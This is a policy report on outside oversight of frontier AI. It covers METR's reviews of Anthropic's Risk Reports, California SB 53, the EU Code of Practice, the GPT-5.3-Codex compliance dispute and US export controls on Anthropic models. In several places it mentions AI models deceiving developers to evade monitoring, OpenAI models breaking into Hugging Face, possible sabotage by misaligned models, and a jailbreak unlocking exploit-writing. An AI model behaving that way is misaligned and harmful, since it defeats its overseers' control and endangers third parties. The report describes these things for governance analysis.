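Anthropic tried out these reviews before any model required one. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR then examined part of the first full Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The worry is that very fast research could produce new weapons, or upset the balance of power between countries, before anyone could respond.

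METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer.

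Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five never directly answered the question again. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. It had no reason to think that these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of them.

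METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. Ruling that out was not enough, because a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgement on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Its marking scheme separates "analytical rigor" from "agreement with claim", which roughly correspond to a reasonableness review and a fresh assessment. METR found significant problems with the analytical rigor of Anthropic's report but gave it a pass on agreement with the claim.

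That result offers limited reassurance for a release decision, because much of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared after the launch. METR (2026) wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. A reviewer with a veto in February would have had good reason to delay the model and ask for more evidence, even though the model turned out not to be dangerous in this way.

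Anthropic responded by sharing more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR therefore published a second version of its review that dropped one significant objection and one minor one but kept its main criticisms of the survey. It recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use more neutral wording and let respondents choose any percentage.

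The pilot differed from the policy's rules in two ways. Anthropic could veto publication, though it did not do so and removed nothing. The work took more than seven weeks from its official start to the final versions, while the policy allows 30 days. METR added that it lacked the expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity to investigate properly whether AI research is a good early warning for research in those fields.

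### A factor of two

METR also reviewed two parts of the August Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the part on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the report's internal version and called their work "relatively lightweight". According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

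The other review concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one. In the policy's example, a company's computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain in total. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

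In the public report, Anthropic put the acceleration from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean about a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026),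 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

The public could check little of this. The review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data. The evaluators published their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but a company would have commercial reasons to keep such details secret even without it. An outside reviewer with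 no stake in the company is useful here because they can see the evidence and say whether the redactions matter.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety report was about a single model and the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

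This makes it unclear whether outside review is now compulsory. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. It must have an outside review if the November decision makes the company's models "highly capable" and the report's public version is significantly redacted. But the rule applies to a *model* that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that no existing model has. The policy also lists outside review among the company's plans for this threshold, but according to a footnote, the list summarises other commitments and adds none. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer would interpret these passages. The trustees could make the question irrelevant by requesting a review themselves.

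### Is an argument harder to check than a rule?

Under the earlier versions, an outsider could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards in place. If it had, Anthropic had broken its commitment. A reader of a Risk Report has to follow a long argument, based partly on redacted evidence, and may be able to conclude only that it is unconvincing. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz discusses, objected that version 3 abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

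Anthropic's own record suggests that the old rules were easiest to check where they mattered least. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one set of tests three days late, which anyone could have established from the dates. It also found that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it work through a problem in writing before answering. This lapse mattered more because it could have made a model look safer than it was, but only someone who understood the tests would have noticed it. Anthropic judged that both lapses posed minimal risk.

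Fixed rules also did not ensure that the safeguards were always on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026, mostly while version 2 was in force. This was not necessarily a breach, because version 2 allowed lighter controls for sufficiently trusted users, and somebody would have had to decide whether the contractors qualified. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the August Risk Report, which supports requiring the company to explain how its safeguards have worked in practice.

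GovAI, an AI governance research group, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. It welcomed the extra transparency but noted that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It was also concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

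This defence supports asking for a reasoned assessment and having experts criticise it, because the dispute over 1.97 shows that a precise threshold can give a false impression of certainty. But difficulty in measuring a threshold does not justify removing the duty to stop once a model has clearly crossed it. Anthropic removed that duty because it did not want to stop while its competitors continued. Whether that was right is a question of competition and acceptable risk, which a better Risk Report would not settle.

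## California and EU law: checking developers against their own frameworks

Since January 2026, California has been able to penalise a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. EU rules also start from a framework each developer writes, but EU officials have much wider powers to examine it and the models it covers. Neither law requires an official's approval before a release, so officials mostly check what a company has already decided.

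### California's Senate Bill 53

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the important duties apply only to large developers.

The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

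A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the governance practices that ensure staff follow the framework. The Act sets no thresholds of its own and no minimum quality for the safeguards. A developer can change its framework at any time, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give reasons.

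The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report contains basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it contains all this information.

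These rules would have settled part of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model uses enough computing power to be covered, a developer that offers it to the public must provide a report that day, even if it calls the release "experimental". But giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could still argue that the rule doesn't cover a limited trial like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. Each developer also uses criteria in its own framework to decide when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report.

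A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

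The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only under the deception category. To determine whether OpenAI owed the state a report, an official would have had to decide whether the models had used deception and what their behaviour implied about future danger.

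Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and share their reports with directors at least quarterly, excluding any director whom a report accuses. These protections matter because no state office is responsible for testing models, and only a company's staff may be able to see a breach inside it.

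### What Californian officials can check from documents

| Duty | What an official needs |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework on the ten subjects | The company's website and the list in the Act |
| Publish a report by the day of release | The two dates and the required contents |
| Explain a material change within 30 days | The dates, and a view on whether the change was material |
| Send summaries of internal risks on schedule | The Office's own records |
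| Report an incident within 15 days | The date of discovery, and often a view on whether the event qualifies |
| Make no misleading statement about risk | Evidence of the real risk and of what the company had reason to believe |
| Follow the framework | Anything from a date to a full technical assessment, depending on the wording |

An official with no technical training can complete the first two checks, but only to confirm that each required item is present. A framework that covers security in one paragraph with no substance would arguably pass. For the invented release file, the public report would have to summarise the hacking test and its result, but the state would not automatically receive the test log or the notes on the four filter failures.

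The duty to follow the framework could matter most, but its effect depends on how the company words the framework. If a developer has promised not to release a model that answers more than 1 in 20 restricted questions, the attorney general can show a breach with the test result alone. If it has promised that risks will be "sufficiently minimized", the attorney general has to persuade a judge that the safeguards were inadequate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. A precise promise therefore creates more legal risk than a vague one. Because California can penalise a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make it, the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer loose wording.

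New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, leaving courts to decide what risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after legislators agreed to replace this text with duties modelled on California's. Under the agreed terms, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

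### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The duties in the Act are general, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in its safety and security chapter how a company can meet them. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

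A signatory's framework has to contain more than the ten descriptions California requires. It must define tiers of risk, outline the safeguards for each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. It must also state and justify the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and explain who in the company is responsible for what. If governments or other outsiders influence whether a model goes ahead, the framework has to describe how.

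Several of these duties have deadlines, which an official can check by comparing dates. The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Before a model goes on the market, the company must also complete a full risk assessment. Staff identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, staff add safeguards and repeat the assessment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories promise to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on the outcome. An official can confirm that the company completed every step, but deciding whether the risk was acceptable takes substantive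 judgement.

Requiring criteria in advance still helps a lay official. In the invented release file, the head of safety calls the remaining risk "low" but gives no criterion for acceptable risk, and an official could reject the memo for that reason without knowing anything about hacking. If the company had set a limit of five filter failures in 200 hours of testing in its framework, the official could confirm that four failures were within it. But the official would need a security specialist to judge whether five was a sensible limit, and the company would have chosen that number itself.

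Signatories to the Code must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, including any lapses and the reasons for them. Signatories also commit to keeping the framework "state-of-the-art". A company that fully followed an outdated framework would therefore fall short of the Code, though in California it would probably comply with the law.

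### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The EU had recently postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the delay does not affect these powers.

The Office can demand documents and information from a company. If these are insufficient, or if the EU's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluation may include access to source code. The Office can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. California would need to prove thousands of separate violations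 to reach a comparable sum.

So the Office can choose how closely to look. It can check whether a framework is complete, ask whether the company's reasons support its finding that a risk is acceptable, or order new tests and reach its own conclusion. SB 53 has no equivalent to that last option. The Office can also act on a dangerous model even if the company filed every document on time.

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office will turn first to "technical compliance dialogues" with companies, and will use its new powers where these do not suffice. If a company offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is a sensible way to fix technical problems quickly, but the talks are private, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are challenging a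 company's risk estimates or only asking for missing paperwork.

Staff numbers will probably decide which it is. Christoph describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Office's work is also growing, since the EU has made it the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission has said it will trust the Code's signatories more and send them fewer information requests. That saves effort, but most of the leading developers have signed, so the Office will defer more to the companies with the most important models.

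### How much the frameworks promise

Both laws depend on what companies put in their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers scored each company on every criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement.

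Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

Governance showed the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the score that combining the best existing practices would have produced, 75%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries more easily than methods for analysing AI risks, but few had done so. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, for which it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

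These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they depend more on whether a commitment is present than on its quality. They also depend partly on the researchers' own judgement. A developer with careful staff and a short document would score badly. This weakness matters less to a regulator than to someone looking for the safest company, because California can enforce only what is in the document.

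Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The study concludes that outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company has kept such commitments. The two laws now use the frameworks to hold companies to account, but the study concludes that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own practice.

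### One document for the law, another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

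OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written to meet legal duties |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
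| Dangers | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| A model reaches the top level | OpenAI halts development until it has a standard for safeguards at that level | No fixed response; release depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice | Refers to the Preparedness Framework for details |

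The legal document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, as well as two additional dangers. One of these is manipulation, where OpenAI describes its work as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring models after release. The document's three tiers for hacking and biology largely reuse the framework's High and Critical thresholds, but it lacks the framework's fixed consequences, most importantly the duty to halt development.

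Lawyers have a large part in running the framework. They decide which updates are necessary and manage them, and the company conducts "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to check that risk management staff follow the framework. In Europe, the provider of the models is a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk and receive material updates. The framework does not describe the directors' qualifications or give them explicit power to block a release. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on deployments, so the Irish directors appear to oversee decisions that the chief executive makes in San Francisco.

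The lawyers can check a good deal from the documents. OpenAI has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail, so a compliance lawyer can send back a memo that lists no such conditions. But deciding whether a model has reached a tier takes the same "holistic judgment" as under the Preparedness Framework. Staff accept the remaining risk after considering its scale and probability, the safeguards and "appropriate safety margins". The framework gives no figure for any of these, so a lawyer can confirm that staff applied a margin but not that it was wide enough.

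Keeping the two documents separate has several advantages. A company that faces a penalty for every broken promise will make fewer promises, and safety staff who want to try a stricter rule might have to get it past a legal department worried about liability. With a separate voluntary policy, safety staff can set ambitious rules and change their tests as they learn. A voluntary policy can also cover models that the law does not. OpenAI's policy applies regardless of how much computing power a model used, so a small but dangerous model would still get a review. Officials also benefit, because they get a document that follows the structure of the law.

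The rules with the most content may be the ones nobody can enforce. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would stop developers from quietly abandoning transparency practices. Two months later, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company dropped its commitment to stop if its safeguards fell short. It did this openly and gave reasons, unlike the quiet retreat it had warned about. But the commitment was in the voluntary document, and the law gave nobody a say in its removal.

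The law still covers the voluntary policies to some extent. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework and then announced that it had complied, the attorney general could sue over the announcement, unless OpenAI had made it in good faith and with reasonable grounds. In Europe, officials could also argue that a company's stricter internal rules show what the state of the art is, and ask why the framework it uses to comply with the law falls short of them.

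A company could instead write a single document covering both the EU Code and SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this, marking which passages come from which law and which go further than the law requires. The legal minimum may guarantee little, since METR wrote the draft to meet or exceed both laws' requirements yet warns that it does not believe the example reduces risks to acceptable levels.

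### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI had not yet published its second document when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release broke the Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The claim was potentially the first test of the Act.

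OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model High for cybersecurity, the first time the company had used that rating. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but treated it as High because the company could not rule this out.

The dispute was about what that rating requires. A table in the Preparedness Framework lists each threshold beside the risk it creates and the safeguards it requires. For a High rating in cybersecurity, OpenAI lists safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition in that column. In the risk column, however, OpenAI explains that a model able to get around its controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions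 without human direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every model with a High rating needed the safeguards. It promised to clarify the wording in a later version. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

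The complainants have the better reading of the text. The column that states the requirement contains no exception, and a separate table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that requirement. But OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to sabotage the company that uses it. A judge or an official could weigh these arguments without knowing anything about machine learning.

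OpenAI wrote that it had monitored internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the rule applied, then by its own account OpenAI had not fully met it.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends instead on whether the model had long-range autonomy, a technical question that no official could answer from the file. OpenAI had no robust test for this, so it relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the opinion of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress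 on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This is a reason for doubt, though it does not prove that the model could run a whole attack unaided.

OpenAI also assumed that the model had High hacking ability when it could not rule this out, but accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked High autonomy when it could not measure autonomy properly. It already had the safeguards against outside misuse that the hacking assumption triggered, but was still developing those it would have needed if it had assumed High autonomy too. A consistent rule for doubtful cases would have been more convincing, and a lay reviewer could have asked for one.

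OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and there appears to have been no public decision on the complaint. Even if the state had agreed with the Midas Project, the penalty would have been at most $1 million per violation, and according to the study of twelve frameworks, it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but none for failing to follow a framework, so an honest misreading would not obviously have been a defence.

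The complaint came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, who argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The state later sued over the break-in, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes a case based on public nuisance and unfair competition law. By November OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools, which is at least part of what the Midas Project had asked for. OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording it promised.

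The same complaint would be harder to bring today because OpenAI now has a separate framework for SB 53, which omits the disputed rule. This framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases" and requires no particular safeguard against misalignment when a model reaches the second tier for hacking. A complainant would have to show that OpenAI had accepted too much risk, which would take far more evidence than a table and a system card.

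## The US government's review before release

The United States has no federal law like California's SB 53. Federal officials review new models under an executive order, but developers' cooperation is voluntary and the order gives no one the power to block a release. In June 2026, officials instead used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

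President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier draft in May, partly because of concerns about its longer review period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns the defence of American computer systems, but Section 3 deals with new models.

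Under that section, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Read strictly, the wording lets the director choose only the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as also letting the director decide which models have reached that threshold. Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

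The agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than a month.

Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue merely because officials had ignored the order.

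The government's review covers only part of a release decision. The NSA judges only a model's hacking ability, and the order does not require anyone to judge whether the safeguards are good enough or the residual risk is acceptable. In the case of the invented release file, the agency would want to know about the result of 31 out of 50 on the hacking tasks, but no official would have to assess the filter that testers beat four times.

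The voluntary part of the review is limited to handing over the model, which a developer can decline to do. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026), which quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objecting that the agency decides by "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

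Before the order, the main federal tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, noted that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed that month about who should do this work. The order largely settled the dispute in the NSA's favour. The agencies designing the benchmark must consult the Commerce Department, but the department does not make the decision.

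Days after the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, 2026). Senator Ted Budd addressed these reports in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). By November the unit had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and had no permanent head (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

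Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House wanted the unit to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that this would let politics affect the findings, while others thought it might bring the unit more influence and money. Both could happen, but if testers publish nothing and report to the people who negotiate with developers, outsiders can't tell whether a finding is technical or political.

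### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, shortly after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even a foreign citizen working for Anthropic in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

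The evidence came from Amazon. Researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, and White House officials checked the findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, then urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asked for more time and information but promised nothing. The order followed soon after their call. A senior official told Politico it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", a remark quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

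Accounts of the jailbreak differ widely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the public reporting, describes a bypass that gave access to abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the model found a few minor, known flaws in the demonstration it reviewed, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a bypass.

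Anthropic also distinguished narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Before the launch, testers from the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model, so Anthropic argued that recalling a product over one would stop nearly all releases by any developer. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to fail a model, the model in the invented file would fail as soon as its testers got past the filter once.

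Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the flaw, but others could test its comparison with GPT-5.5. The government published nothing similar. It may also have been worried about Chinese access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported fears that a Chinese organisation had obtained Mythos, and a comparison of jailbreaks would not show whether it had.

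The fullest official account came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. He told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's function. He confirmed that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau does not need their approval for letters like the one it sent to Anthropic.

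White House officials cited the NSA and Kessler cited CAISI, but the public has seen no finding from either body. Bessent and Lutnick both came to government from finance, so they are lay people in judging how severe a jailbreak is. They had one expert opinion from an agency and a contrary one from the company. Giving Amodei the time he asked for would have let them put each side's case to the other. The government's best reply is that the matter was urgent. If the bypass really gave attackers working exploits, even a few hours mattered, and that would justify a short suspension with the reasons to follow within days.

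The letter's legal grounds were also disputed, for reasons that did not depend on how dangerous Fable was. The letter relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown called the use of these powers unprecedented. The bureau had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and between 2009 and 2014 it had advised three times that using software remotely is not an export. According to an essay for Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad.

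Anthropic got the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lifted by negotiating. It sent technical staff to Washington, and on 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to Bove (2026), he also wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A customer with staff in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority.

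Fable came back with tighter guardrails and passed more requests to weaker models, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, criticised the administration for not explaining which changes had made the model safe. Without that explanation, other developers could not learn from the case what to fix before their own releases.

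### GPT-5.6 waits for a green light

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. It had shown officials the model's capabilities beforehand, and at their request it released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, quotes a post in which Sam Altman announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

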